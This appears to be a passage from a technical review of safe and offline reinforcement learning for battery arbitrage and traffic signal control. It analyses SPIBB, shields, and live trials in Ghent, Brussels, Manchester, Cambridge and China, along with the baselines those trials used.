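The main experiment simulated a roundabout with 68 detectors and eleven phases. A-DAC learned from a week of records from a controller that cycled through all the phases regardless of traffic. It clearly outperformed that controller and matched a policy that had learned by trial and error in the simulator, taking 113 minutes compared with 660 for trial and error. Several other offline methods did not improve on the cycling controller. When the records came from a half-trained policy instead, a method that partly imitates recorded actions improved on that policy the most.

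SUMO produced both the records and the test traffic, so the experiment did not test learning from real road data. The cycling controller also made the task easier because it ran every phase at a wide range of queue lengths. Records from actuated signals, which skip empty phases, would contain fewer alternatives to learn from.

### Improving on the old controller with a guarantee

A-DAC's bound compares its policy with an unknown optimum, but a city or battery owner needs to know whether the new policy will do worse than the old controller. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, address this with a method known as SPIBB. It changes the baseline controller's behaviour only where the records contain enough evidence:

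1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. If an action appears no more than $N_\wedge$ times in a state, copy the probability with which the baseline takes it there.
3. Give the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated Q-value among those with enough records.

Suppose the baseline charges with a probability of 10%, idles with 60% and discharges with 30% in some state, and $N_\wedge$ is 20. If the records for that state show charging three times and each other action more than 20 times, the new policy still charges with a probability of 10%. The other 90% goes to idling or discharging, whichever has the higher Q-value. In a rare state with a price above €1,000, every action may have too few records. The new policy then copies the baseline, so if the baseline discharges at such prices, the new policy does too.

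The guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\left(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_0) - \zeta\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This is the requirement to do no worse than the baseline, apart from a permitted shortfall $\zeta$. The size of that shortfall is

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - \left(\hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi_0)\right)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of any return, and the bracket is the improvement estimated from the records.

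In practice, the first term is very large. Researchers have run SPIBB on a small benchmark with 26 states and five actions, using $N_\wedge = 7$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. At 90% confidence, these settings make the first term about 218 times $V_{\max}$, although one policy can fall short of another by at most twice $V_{\max}$. Reducing the term to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ would require an $N_\wedge$ of about 33 million. The evidence for SPIBB at realistic thresholds therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues tested it on grid worlds, random decision processes and a simulated navigation task, but not on batteries or traffic signals.

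SPIBB also needs records in which the baseline varied its actions. A price-threshold controller always takes the same action at a given price, so its records contain no alternatives and SPIBB would reproduce it unchanged. Replay can supply the missing alternatives for a small battery but not for an intersection, where the old controller would have had to try other phases occasionally.

SPIBB also relies on the baseline being safe. If the old controller takes a dangerous action in a rare state, the new policy copies it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore builds a shield from the same records and applies it to both the baseline and the new policy. Users have to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

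The shield first estimates each transition probability and adds a margin of error that shrinks as the number of records $N$ grows:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. Suppose that extending a green blocked the intersection in 5% of recorded cases. With 50 records and $\delta_T = 0.001$, the margin is 28 percentage points, so the true probability could be as high as 33%. With 5,000 records, it could be at most 8%. The shield uses the worst probability within the margin. If the user accepts a 10% risk, the shield blocks the action with 50 records and can allow it with 5,000.

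With high confidence, after any action the shield allows, the policy can still continue in a way that keeps the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the user's threshold. But the shield doesn't account for risks already taken, so small risks at many decisions can add up to more than the threshold over a day. The guarantee of performing no worse than the baseline now applies to the shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the original.

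Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four toy problems. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. The shield helped most when data was scarce. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar approach to policies that learn by trial and error, and offers a high-confidence guarantee both during and after training.

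### Which kind of safety each method provides

| Method | Never breaks a hard limit | Bounds average or worst-case costs | Does no worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask or shield | Yes, for the rules it contains | Only if a rule caps the cost directly | No |
| Constrained optimisation | No | Average cost, under training conditions | No |
| Distributional RL with a risk term | No | Reduces tail losses without a bound | No |
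| Ghent policy correction | Learned, not guaranteed | No | In tests only |
| SafeLight, rules correct the action | Yes for its left-turn rules, no for collisions | No | In tests against fixed-time control only |
| A-DAC | No | No | In tests only; its bound refers to the best possible policy |
| SPIBB | No | No | Yes, with high probability and a permitted shortfall |
| SPIBB with a shield | Limits the risk from each decision, with high confidence | No | Yes, compared with the shielded baseline |

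No single method meets all three requirements, but methods can be combined. A signal controller could use a mask to enforce minimum green times and allow only permitted switches, constrained optimisation to limit hard braking, and SPIBB to limit the risk of longer delays than before. The mask should be in place during training so that the policy never relies on forbidden switches.

Large trading losses are the hardest harm to rule out. A shield could reliably stop the battery from discharging whenever the indicative price is negative, but the owner's trades settle at the final price. If the indicative price is €50 when the battery discharges and the final price is −€500, the owner loses money even though the shield worked as designed.

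## How did learned trading policies perform on real batteries?

Live tests of learned policies on batteries have been few, short and small. In two tests in Ghent, policies earned 2% and 6.7% less on a home battery than in simulation. In a longer test in Brussels, bills were about a quarter higher under a policy that was still learning than under conventional controllers on the same equipment.

### A week of imbalance trading in Ghent

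Karimi Madahi and colleagues tested their corrected policy in HomeLab, a real house that Ghent University and the research institute imec use for experiments. Its battery has a power of 4 kW and a capacity of 8 kWh, a thousandth the size of the simulated one. The policy, trained on 2023 prices, controlled this battery from 21 to 28 January 2024. Every two minutes, the software fetched Elia's latest indicative price, ran the policy, and sent the chosen action to the battery through a small computer in the house.

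The battery's profit was €5.6 a day, 6.7% less than the €6 from a simulation on the same week's prices. If both figures are rounded to the nearest ten cents, the gap could be anywhere from 5% to 8%. Elia settles imbalances with balance responsible parties, not households, so the profit is presumably the battery's measured power valued at the imbalance price rather than money that anyone received.

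The researchers give three causes for the shortfall, the first of which is delay. Fetching the price and calculating an action took 3 seconds, sending the command took 2, and the battery needed another 5 on average to change its power. Each new action therefore took effect about 10 seconds into a 120-second step.

The 10-second delay is 8% of the step, but it affects profit only when the action changes, because a battery told to keep charging does so during the delay. Suppose the policy switches from charging to discharging at a price of €200 per MWh. For 10 seconds, the battery draws 4 kW instead of supplying 4 kW. The difference is 0.022 kWh, worth 0.44 cents, and the owner can still sell the extra energy later. Even if that energy were worthless, the policy would have to make about 90 such switches a day to lose 40 cents.

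The second cause was a fault at Elia that delayed the publication of prices from 22:00 on 22 January until 7:00 the next morning, so the policy lacked the values it needed. The simulation presumably used prices that Elia published afterwards, since otherwise the fault would have affected both results. At €6 a day, a battery earns €2.25 in nine hours, and the total shortfall over seven days was about €2.80. If that night was as profitable as an average one and the battery earned nothing, the fault explains about 80% of the shortfall.

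The third cause was heat. Frequent switching between charging and discharging sometimes warmed the battery and made it less efficient. The simulated battery had a constant efficiency and the reward did not account for heating, so training did not teach the policy to avoid it.

Karimi Madahi and colleagues do not report how much of the 40 cents came from each of the three causes. This matters to an owner because delay and heating recur every day, while a nine-hour fault may not happen again for months. If the fault caused most of the loss, the gap in an ordinary week would be much smaller than 6.7%. But a fault during a price spike could cost far more than this one did.

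### What one week in January cannot show

The live and simulated profits are based on the same prices, so the gap between them measures how well the equipment carried out the policy's decisions, not how good those decisions were. A policy badly suited to 2024 would have earned little in both the simulator and the house, and the gap could still have been small.

The €6 is some evidence of how the policy performs in a new year, because it had trained only on 2023 prices. But neither a price-threshold controller nor the uncorrected policy ran alongside it, so there is no baseline for comparison. The researchers could have made a rough comparison without a second battery by replaying the week's prices to all three controllers.

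A comparison with simple thresholds would have been useful because the week seems to have been unusually profitable. The policy earned €6 a day from 8 kWh of capacity, or €750 per MWh, compared with €465 per MWh on the 2023 test days. Prices probably swung more than usual that week, in which case simple thresholds may have done well too.

The trial also provides little evidence about whether the correction makes the policy safer. The 3.2% that the correction added in simulation would be about 19 cents a day here, less than half of what the battery lost in execution. The correction's two price rules apply only at extreme prices, such as €1,500 per MWh or more. At the 2023 rate, an average of only 0.27 quarter-hours out of the 672 in a week would have had a price above €1,000. The week of the trial may well have had no price at which either rule applied.

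In *HomeLabGym*, Van Puyvelde, Verwee and colleagues (2024) describe another test in the same house. They trained a standard DQN in simulation on Belgian day-ahead prices from 2023 and ran it on the home battery for four days, again without a second controller for comparison. Its reward was 2% lower on the real battery than in simulation. The real battery often charged at less than the 1 kW set by the policy, so it filled more slowly than the simulated one.

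One would expect a smaller gap with day-ahead prices, because they are known the day before and at that time changed only once an hour. A ten-second delay or a late publication therefore does little harm. However, the two tests used different algorithms as well as different markets, and both were very short.

### Profit as a share of perfect foresight

One way to judge the €6 would be to compare it with the perfect-foresight profit, which is the most the battery could have earned if its owner had known every price in advance. Researchers calculate this afterwards by finding the most profitable schedule that the battery's power, capacity and losses allow.

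Suppose electricity prices over four successive quarter-hours are €50, €20, €180 and €90 per MWh. A battery starts empty, stores up to 1 MWh without losses, and can fill or empty within one quarter-hour. A controller with perfect foresight buys at €20 and sells at €180, for a profit of €160. A controller that buys at €50 and sells at €180 earns €130, or 81% of the perfect-foresight profit.

The share of perfect-foresight profit that a live battery earns is the product of two factors:

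$$\frac{R_{\text{live}}}{R_{\text{PF}}} = \frac{R_{\text{sim}}}{R_{\text{PF}}}\,(1-g), \qquad g = 1-\frac{R_{\text{live}}}{R_{\text{sim}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{live}}$, $R_{\text{sim}}$ and $R_{\text{PF}}$ are the profits in live operation, in simulation and with perfect foresight, all on the same prices. The ratio $R_{\text{sim}}/R_{\text{PF}}$ reflects how good the decisions are, and $g$ is the gap between simulation and live operation. In the Ghent trial $g$ was 6.7%, but the trial doesn't show how good the decisions were.

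If perfect foresight would have earned €10 a day that week, the policy captured 60% of that in simulation and 56% live. A rival policy that captured 80% in simulation and lost 15% of its profit in execution would have captured 68% live. It would have earned €1.20 a day more than the first policy, even though it lost more than twice as large a share of its simulated profit.

A strategy's share of the perfect-foresight profit is hard to compare across batteries. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) includes results for a naive strategy based on day-ahead prices. The strategy earned 15% of the perfect-foresight profit with a 10 MWh battery that takes one hour to discharge, and 44% with a battery of the same capacity that takes four hours. The strategy's own profit was only 13% higher with the slower battery. Most of the difference came from the perfect-foresight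 profit, which was 61% lower, probably because a slower battery cannot exploit brief price swings even with perfect foresight.

The same improvement can also look large or small depending on what it is compared with. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) compares forecasting methods for a 1 MW, 4 MWh battery in India, using past data and no live trading. The best method earned about 47,000 rupees a year more than its closest competitor. That is 16% of the competitor's regret (the profit it lost through avoidable decision errors), but 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect foresight.

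### Four controllers in Brussels

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that had both benchmarks the Ghent trials lacked. The test reproduced the electrical installations of four houses, each with solar panels and a battery of between 3.55 and 15.3 kWh. Electric heaters imitated household consumption and electric car charging. The controllers had to keep the electricity bill low under hourly day-ahead prices. The bill also included network charges and a fee for the highest demand in any quarter-hour, so arbitrage was only part of the task.

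Four controllers took part:

- The RL controller set the power of the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes and kept learning during the test.
- The rule-based controller stored surplus solar power, used it when the house needed electricity, and charged the car immediately.
- The decision-tree controller followed a short list of if-then rules that an optimiser had found in a simulator.
- Model predictive control forecast consumption and solar output, and recalculated the cheapest plan every 15 minutes.

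Some houses had better batteries than others, so the controllers moved to a different house every day at 15:00, with all the batteries full. Between 11 April and 17 June 2024, each controller completed 12 usable days in each house. The grid operator's official meters recorded the energy, and the researchers calculated the bills. The last column of the table gives the energy drawn or supplied beyond the limit of the grid connection.

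| Controller | Live cost (€) | Simulated cost (€) | Live cost above simulation | Energy beyond the grid limit (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, still learning | 216.1 | 208.6 | 3.6% | 593.9 |
| Simple rules | 171.7 | 166.6 | 3.1% | 408.4 |
| Decision trees | 171.7 | 169.9 | 1.1% | 27.1 |
| Model predictive control | 172.8 | 157.8 | 9.5% | 295.5 |

The gap between simulation and live operation was much smaller for RL than for model predictive control, but RL cost €43 more. Its decisions were also expensive in the simulator.

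However, the policy was still learning. It had first learned to imitate the simple rules from three months of data, and then had only 1,152 live decisions in each house to improve on them. During the 12 days, it moved closer to the perfect-foresight result in three houses and slightly away from it in the fourth. In an earlier simulated study that Ruddick and colleagues cite, RL took about 19 weeks to reach 95% of the performance of model predictive control and about two years to match it. They estimate that two years of steady improvement would add about €334 to a household's bills.

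The discount factor may also have hurt the policy's performance. It was 0.7 per 15-minute step, a value from an earlier tuning study. A euro saved six hours later therefore counted for about 0.02 cents, which left the policy with almost no incentive to store midday solar power for the evening.

Software errors raised the cost of model predictive control. Because some measurements were missing, its forecasting program received the previous day's data in the wrong order and predicted solar power in the middle of the night. When the researchers reproduced this error and two others in the simulator, the simulated cost rose from €157.8 to €165, which accounts for about half of the difference between the simulated and live costs. A conventional controller can thus lose more performance than a learned one when it moves from simulation to live operation.

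In simulation, the bill with perfect foresight would have been between €137.9 and €139.5. The simple rules cost about €33 more than that, and none of the more sophisticated controllers cost less than the simple rules. Better foresight would not save the full €33, because the simple rules also cost €5 less in the simulator than on the real battery.

### When the shield had the wrong model

The Brussels test also evaluated a shield in live operation. Every five seconds, this program checked the commands of all four controllers. If a command would have taken the house over the 9.2 kW limit of its grid connection, the shield replaced it with the closest safe one. Even so, every controller exceeded the limit at times.

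Much of the excess came from battery behaviour at low charge that the manufacturers had not documented. One battery stopped discharging at 5%. Another could not resume discharging below 10% until it had charged above that level. As a result, the shield's calculations included power that the batteries did not deliver.

The shield also checked only active power, the part that does useful work. The heaters' control equipment drew reactive power too, which adds load to the cables without doing useful work, and one house's main circuit breaker blew. Halfway through the test, the researchers added reactive power to the shield's model.

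The RL controller had the largest total excess, partly because it explored high charging rates for the battery and the car at the same time. The decision trees charged the car slowly, so they rarely came near the limit and seldom needed the shield. Staying away from a limit gives a controller some protection against errors in the shield's model that a controller relying on constant correction lacks.

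Ruddick and colleagues discarded 19 of the 67 days because of server restarts, batteries that stopped responding, tripped breakers and missing data. Leaving out these days keeps the comparison between controllers fair, but an owner's electricity bill would include them. The Ghent result includes its nine-hour fault. The thesis *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) presents the Brussels experiment again, so it is not a second trial.

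### RL on other energy equipment

Ruddick and colleagues also summarise a three-week test by Touzani and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A policy trained in a simulator controlled the battery, heating and cooling in a building with solar panels. Touzani and colleagues reported cost savings of up to 39.6%, but this figure does not separate the battery's contribution from that of the heating and cooling.

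Results from an industrial site were less favourable. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports on a policy that controlled heat storage and combined heat and power units for three live days, after a 90-day evaluation in simulation. The policy met the site's demand less reliably than the rule-based controller and earned a much lower total reward, even though the researchers had calibrated their simulator. Three days are too few to estimate the size of the difference. The policy often switched the storage between charging and discharging without exploiting changes in energy prices. The researchers blame the lack of forecasts in the policy's state, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that undervalued later savings.

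Su and colleagues' review of power systems includes real-world cases from gas turbines, building and data-centre cooling, and coal plants, but none of battery arbitrage. DeepMind and Google reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites with commercial cooling systems. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, reported that a system it had helped to launch cut electricity use by nearly 12% in pilots at small data centres. These figures come from organisations involved in the projects, not from independent measurements.

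In four Chinese coal plants, a policy trained on recorded data raised combustion efficiency by at most 0.52% in experiments lasting 1 to 1.5 hours. This is the only case that the review explicitly links to a safe RL method, a Lagrange multiplier. Su and colleagues include the other cases because they assume that any RL method used in practice must avoid violating constraints. The Brussels results give reason to doubt that assumption, because the controllers there exceeded the grid limit despite a shield.

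Moving from one test house to many homes is also difficult. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) describes a few pioneering field trials of RL, mostly in heating and cooling, and concludes that none of the approaches was generic enough for dozens of homes with different equipment. Research on the Belgian trading problem also continues on market data. For example, *Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines forecasts with a fast learned policy and evaluates it on Belgian balancing data rather than in live operation.

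### Commercial trading software

Large batteries already trade through software, though not necessarily with RL. Ganesh and Bunn write in *Algorithmic Trading of Real-time Electricity with Machine Learning* (2024) that algorithmic trading is becoming the dominant approach in many electricity markets. The term covers any program that places orders automatically, including one that follows price thresholds or solves an optimisation problem with forecast prices. They developed their own RL traders, one of them for a battery, in an experimental setting.

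A software vendor's revenue figure is therefore evidence for RL only if the vendor discloses that a learned policy made the decisions. Even then, revenue reported as a percentage of what perfect foresight would have earned can mislead. Suppose a battery could have earned €100,000 in the day-ahead market with perfect foresight, but earned €80,000 there and another €30,000 by selling reserve power. A vendor that divides the €110,000 total by €100,000 can advertise 110% of perfect foresight.

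To check such a figure, a buyer needs to know the battery's power and capacity, the dates, the markets included in both numbers, and any limit on daily cycles. For a large battery, the effect of its own trades on prices also matters, which is why *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* extends its results from 1 MW to a 100 MW plant only as a rough estimate. The buyer should also ask what a simple controller would have earned with the same battery on the same days, because in Brussels the simple rules did as well as anything else.

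## How did learned signal policies perform at real intersections?

Learned policies have controlled traffic signals on real streets, but only in small trials, and the developers themselves reported most of the results. The company VivaCity reported 23% shorter journey times at a junction in Salford. In Cambridge, its system did about as well for motor traffic as a recalibrated conventional controller. In a large Chinese city, a language model generated timing plans that human experts approved, and average evening queues were 9.3% shorter than under manual control.

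### Had nobody deployed RL at a signal?

Chen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2022 review that RL signal controllers "have never been deployed". In the main text they added "to our knowledge", which matters because their search could easily have missed a company pilot that appeared only in trade magazines and conference talks. They found review articles through Google Scholar and followed the citations to research papers. When they looked for accounts of signals in operation, they searched for systems that did not use RL.

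A year later, *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* repeated the claim without the qualification. It cites the review by Chen and colleagues among its sources, so the repetition adds little independent evidence.

Two older projects tested the claim. MARLIN, from the University of Toronto, gives each intersection its own RL controller, which can learn to coordinate with its neighbours. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning For Integrated Network (MARLIN) of Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (El-Tantawy and Abdulhai, 2014) reports simulated results for two groups of intersections in Burlington, Ontario. Travel times were 11–25% shorter than under the existing signals in one group and 8–21% shorter in the other. Coordination made little difference in the first group but was necessary in the second.

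*Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* describes a test in which the project's researchers connected a real signal controller and a computer running MARLIN to a traffic simulator. Such a test shows whether the equipment works together, but the cars are still simulated. The 2014 presentation lists field testing in Burlington as a stage of the project but contains no live results, so MARLIN does not disprove the claim.

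VivaCity had its signal control system running at three junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020, according to Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. The company's own article in Future Transport-News, *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, identifies the control method as RL. A manager at the local transport authority, which was also involved, told Traffic Technology Today that VivaCity had made "impressive strides" in developing the system. If a trial counts as a deployment, Chen and colleagues' claim about deployment was already wrong when they published it.

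Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) also called RL untested for complex, coordinated signal control in the field, although VivaCity had by then reported controlling five junctions along one corridor. The University of Toronto's *CivMin researchers win 2025 Excellence in R&D Award from ITS Canada* similarly described a planned trial of eMARLIN-T, a newer system from the same research group, as the first of its kind worldwide. In simulation, eMARLIN-T reduced delay by 30% compared with Toronto's fine-tuned actuated signals. The trial was due to start at four intersections in June 2025, but the announcement contains no field results.

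*Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing*, by Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, describes a system that ran at three major intersections in Richardson, Texas. Each controller adjusts its timings using feedback from the other controllers that the change would affect. Hand-written rules can do this too, so the trial is evidence for learned policies only if the controllers learned their behaviour from rewards.

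### VivaCity in Greater Manchester and Cambridge

VivaCity mounts cameras on lampposts and uses image recognition to count and classify road users, measure their speeds and detect queues. Staff also build and calibrate a simulation of each site. The trial began with three neighbouring junctions and grew to five along the main orbital road on the border between Manchester and Salford. The company improved the system until it could run for long periods without constant human monitoring, with automatic alerts for faults or poor performance.

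The reported benefit varies by source. Future Transport-News reports that journey times through a junction fell by an average of 23%, while Highways News quotes an improvement of "up to 30%" on existing systems. A later account attributes the 23% to a single junction in Salford in 2021, at the end of four years of trials at 15 junctions. If that was the best of the 15, the typical gain was smaller. VivaCity's article does not specify how long the trial lasted or which controller the system replaced. The company measured the performance itself and was still hoping to arrange an independent evaluation.

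Cambridge provided a harder test because a junction listed for the planned trial already ran under MOVA (Connecting Cambridgeshire, 2021). This British system uses detectors to judge whether extending a green light would save more delay than it causes. The organisers planned to measure journey times for cars and buses, and waiting times for cyclists and pedestrians.

Connecting Cambridgeshire later reported that the learned system had managed vehicle congestion as well as MOVA. VivaCity's chief executive described the journey times as similar to those of "a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system", the eighth version of MOVA. According to VivaCity, an external evaluator made the comparison. VivaCity has no reason to understate its own results, so its account is fairly credible evidence that the system did not clearly beat MOVA.

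The stronger baseline probably explains part of the difference between the 23% improvement in Salford and roughly no improvement in Cambridge. It may not explain all of it, because the junctions differed and the Cambridge trial also aimed to help pedestrians and cyclists. VivaCity's chief executive said that the system detected them better than traditional techniques and made it possible to give them priority. If they waited less and drivers lost no time, the system would still be an improvement. But without a figure and a margin of error, "similar" could include a loss of several per cent for drivers.

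### Traffic-R1: a language model that writes timing plans

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a very different live test. The controller is a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It receives a written description of the traffic at an intersection, writes out its reasoning and names the next phase. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

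The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, they used 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved or corrected a proposed phase. The model received a reward for choosing the approved phase and for following the required answer format. In the second, it controlled a simulated network of 16 intersections, and the reward depended on queues and waiting times.

The live trial covered ten intersections in the commercial centre of a major Chinese city, which the researchers do not name. More than 55,000 vehicles pass through this network daily. In the simulator, the model had picked a new phase every 20 seconds. On the street, routine control worked as follows:

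1. A separate forecasting program used 30 days of traffic data to predict the next day's traffic.
2. Traffic-R1 turned the forecast into a timing plan.
3. Experts at the traffic authority reviewed the plan and gave final approval.
4. The signals followed the approved plan.

Most of the time, the intersections therefore ran a preset plan with daily updates, which is closer to fixed-time control than to the second-by-second control usually studied in RL research. The model could respond to incidents in real time, but only under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues explain that safety and regulatory requirements made direct control by the model infeasible.

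For six weeks, the researchers alternated weekly between the new system and manual control by human operators. They measured queues on weekdays from 16:00 to 19:30, excluding public holidays. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3%), and the maximum queue fell from 50.3 to 48.1 (4.4%). Daily staff time fell by about 75%, from over two hours to a little over half an hour.

The paper's abstract reports the gains more cautiously, with average queues more than 5% shorter and operator workload halved. But it describes the model as managing the signals and does not mention that people had to approve the routine plans. The study compared one group of people working with the model to another working without it, so it cannot show what the model would have done alone.

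Each method had at most 15 evenings, and the paper does not report how much queues varied between them. Suppose the average queue varied from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 15%. The standard error of the difference between two 15-evening averages would then be

$$15\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{15}} \approx 5.5\%$$

A 9.3% reduction would be only 1.7 times that, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the standard deviation were 5%, the same reduction would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

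The simulated gains look much larger. On five public data sets from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, average travel times with Traffic-R1 were 21–44% shorter than with fixed-time control, but only 1.5–7.3% shorter than with max-pressure control. The difference between the simulated and live results does not measure how much performance the model lost on the street, because the live trial used other roads, measured queues instead of travel times, compared the system with human operators and had a mandatory pedestrian phase at peak hours.

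Zou and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that the model beat every RL controller in simulation, even those trained specifically for each test network. One of those controllers, Advanced-CoLight, had shorter average travel times than the model on three of the five data sets, although vehicles spent longer waiting.

Three of the researchers worked for PCITECH, a technology company, and the team evaluated its own system. The researchers acknowledge that they could not study drivers' reactions or analyse in detail whether the language model's errors would make signals unstable at a larger scale. The live results cover queues and staff time, but not crashes, hard braking or the longest individual waits.

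### San Anselmo: is the controller learned?

In August 2025, San Anselmo, California, began using what officials call an AI-based controller at The Hub, the busiest intersection in Marin County. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic there fell by about 30%.

The system tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in three dimensions. Up to ten times a second, it simulates how traffic would develop and selects the signal timing that is best for traffic served or for safety, depending on the setting, from a set of allowed plans. Restricting the choice to allowed plans has the same effect as a mask.

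The San Anselmo controller plans by simulation, comparing possible futures while traffic is waiting, as model predictive control does. An RL policy instead does most of its computation in advance, during training. The developer could have combined the two methods, for example by using RL to learn which plans are worth simulating, but the department does not mention RL in its account. The 30% figure therefore should not count as evidence for learned signal policies.

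The size of the benefit is also hard to judge. The department reports that drivers saved a combined 91 hours but doesn't specify the period. If 91 hours is 30% of the original total, drivers had been spending about 300 hours in traffic there. That could be a single day's total, since 40,000 drivers losing 27 seconds each would also lose 300 hours. The account omits the length of the evaluation, the name of the evaluator, and a description of the old signal program.

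### Before-and-after trials

The simplest trial compares traffic before and after a new controller takes over. Its weakness is that other changes over the same period also affect the result. A change in the number of cars matters most, because delay rises steeply as a road approaches its capacity. In a simple queueing model, the average waiting time $w$ follows

$$w \propto \frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $x$ is the share of capacity in use. If $x$ falls from 0.90 to 0.873, a 3% drop in traffic, the waiting time falls by about 24%. The effect at a real signal would be smaller, since drivers also have to wait at red lights on quiet roads. Even so, the start of the school holidays could make a new controller look better than it is.

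In *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022) tested model predictive control, which is not RL, at four intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The test ran from 11:30 to 13:30 on four days in June 2021. After each four-minute wait, the system measured traffic, recalculated how to divide the green time, checked that the new timings were valid for the signal controllers and sent them out. Researchers and city engineers watched on camera, and the signals returned to their old timings at the end of each session.

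Traffic was still changing after the pandemic shutdowns, so Wang and colleagues compared the trial only with the weeks immediately before and after it. The table shows the reduction in delay for the hour starting at 12:00. The last column uses separate data from individual vehicles, for which they do not specify the comparison period.

| Day | Compared with the week before | Compared with the week after | Individual vehicle data |
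|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 30% | 20% | 57% |
| Wednesday | 30% | 32% | 61% |
| Thursday | 23% | 23% | 47% |
| Friday | 8% | 17% | 14% |

Friday's reduction more than doubles if the comparison is with the following Friday instead of the previous one. Averaged over the four days, the reduction is about 23% with either comparison week. But the individual vehicle data give an overall reduction of 45%. Delay probably fell, since every figure in the table shows a reduction, but four lunchtimes of data are not enough to determine by how much.

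### Switching a controller on and off

An alternating trial spreads slow changes in traffic more evenly between the two controllers. Suppose queues are shrinking by 2% of their original length each week for reasons unrelated to the signals. If the old controller runs in weeks 1–3 and the new one in weeks 4–6, the new one runs three weeks later on average and appears about 6% better. If they take turns, as in the Traffic-R1 trial, the new one runs one week later on average and appears 2% better. Over four weeks, the order new, old, old, new would remove the effect of a steady trend.

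A pilot in Peterborough, Ontario, used this approach to compare conventional time-of-day plans with Surtrac, an adaptive system. *Reducing Congestion and Optimizing Signal Timing Systems With Miovision Solutions* reports that eastbound travel times on a busy 1.75 km road were about 11% shorter with Surtrac. The report does not describe Surtrac as RL. The trial was well designed, but the evidence was not fully independent, because Miovision supplied the system and the city used Miovision equipment to collect the travel-time data (Miovision, 2023).

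Alternating between controllers also has drawbacks. Queues left by one controller can affect the first minutes of the next, so researchers should discard the data from just after each switch. Regular drivers may also need weeks to adjust to new timings or find a better route, and a trial that switches every day never shows how they would eventually behave. A long trial does show this, and it covers more seasons. University of Michigan researchers tested a system at 34 intersections in Birmingham, Michigan, for 18 months, whereas the Chattanooga test ran for two hours on each of four days.

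### Why trials take place at bad intersections

Researchers and cities usually pick sites with serious congestion, which are sensible places to look for benefits but are not typical. Wang and colleagues chose their road because city engineers considered it one of the most congested in Chattanooga and traffic there wasted a lot of energy. San Anselmo chose the busiest intersection in the county, and Toronto planned its trial at intersections with more traffic than they could handle.

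Choosing a site because its delays are long can also create an apparent improvement. If a city selects an intersection after a month of unusually long delays, perhaps caused by nearby roadworks, delay will probably fall the next month whatever the city does. This was less of a problem in Chattanooga, where the site was chosen using two and a half years of data.

A percentage reduction in delay at a congested intersection does not apply to the whole city. Suppose 10 of a city's 100 signals account for 30% of all delay. If a new controller reduces delay at those 10 by 30%, the city's total delay falls by 9%. The controller might achieve much less at the other 90, where queues are already short.

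### The choice of baseline

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, compared the same learned policy with two baselines in a simulation of an intersection in Kuwait. The policy reduced average delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control and by 34% compared with actuated control. If the average delay under fixed-time control was 100 seconds, it was 54 seconds under the learned policy. The delay under actuated control was then

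$$\frac{54}{1-0.34} \approx 82 \text{ seconds}$$

Actuated control alone would therefore save 18 of the 46 seconds. A city that already has actuated signals could gain only the other 28.

Even the 34% may be too high for such a city, because the actuated baseline was unusual. At the start of each phase, it set the length of the green according to the number of waiting vehicles $Q$:

$$g = 15 + 45 \times \min\left(\frac{Q}{50},\,1\right) \text{ seconds}$$

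The baseline's green lasts 24 seconds with ten vehicles waiting and 15 seconds with none, whereas ordinary actuated control would skip the empty phase. The learned policy also had to serve every phase for at least 15 seconds, so the comparison is fair under those rules. But the results cover a full day, including quiet hours when an ordinary actuated controller might do much better. Alsaqabi tuned the figure of 50 vehicles on the same day of traffic used for the test, which favours the baseline.

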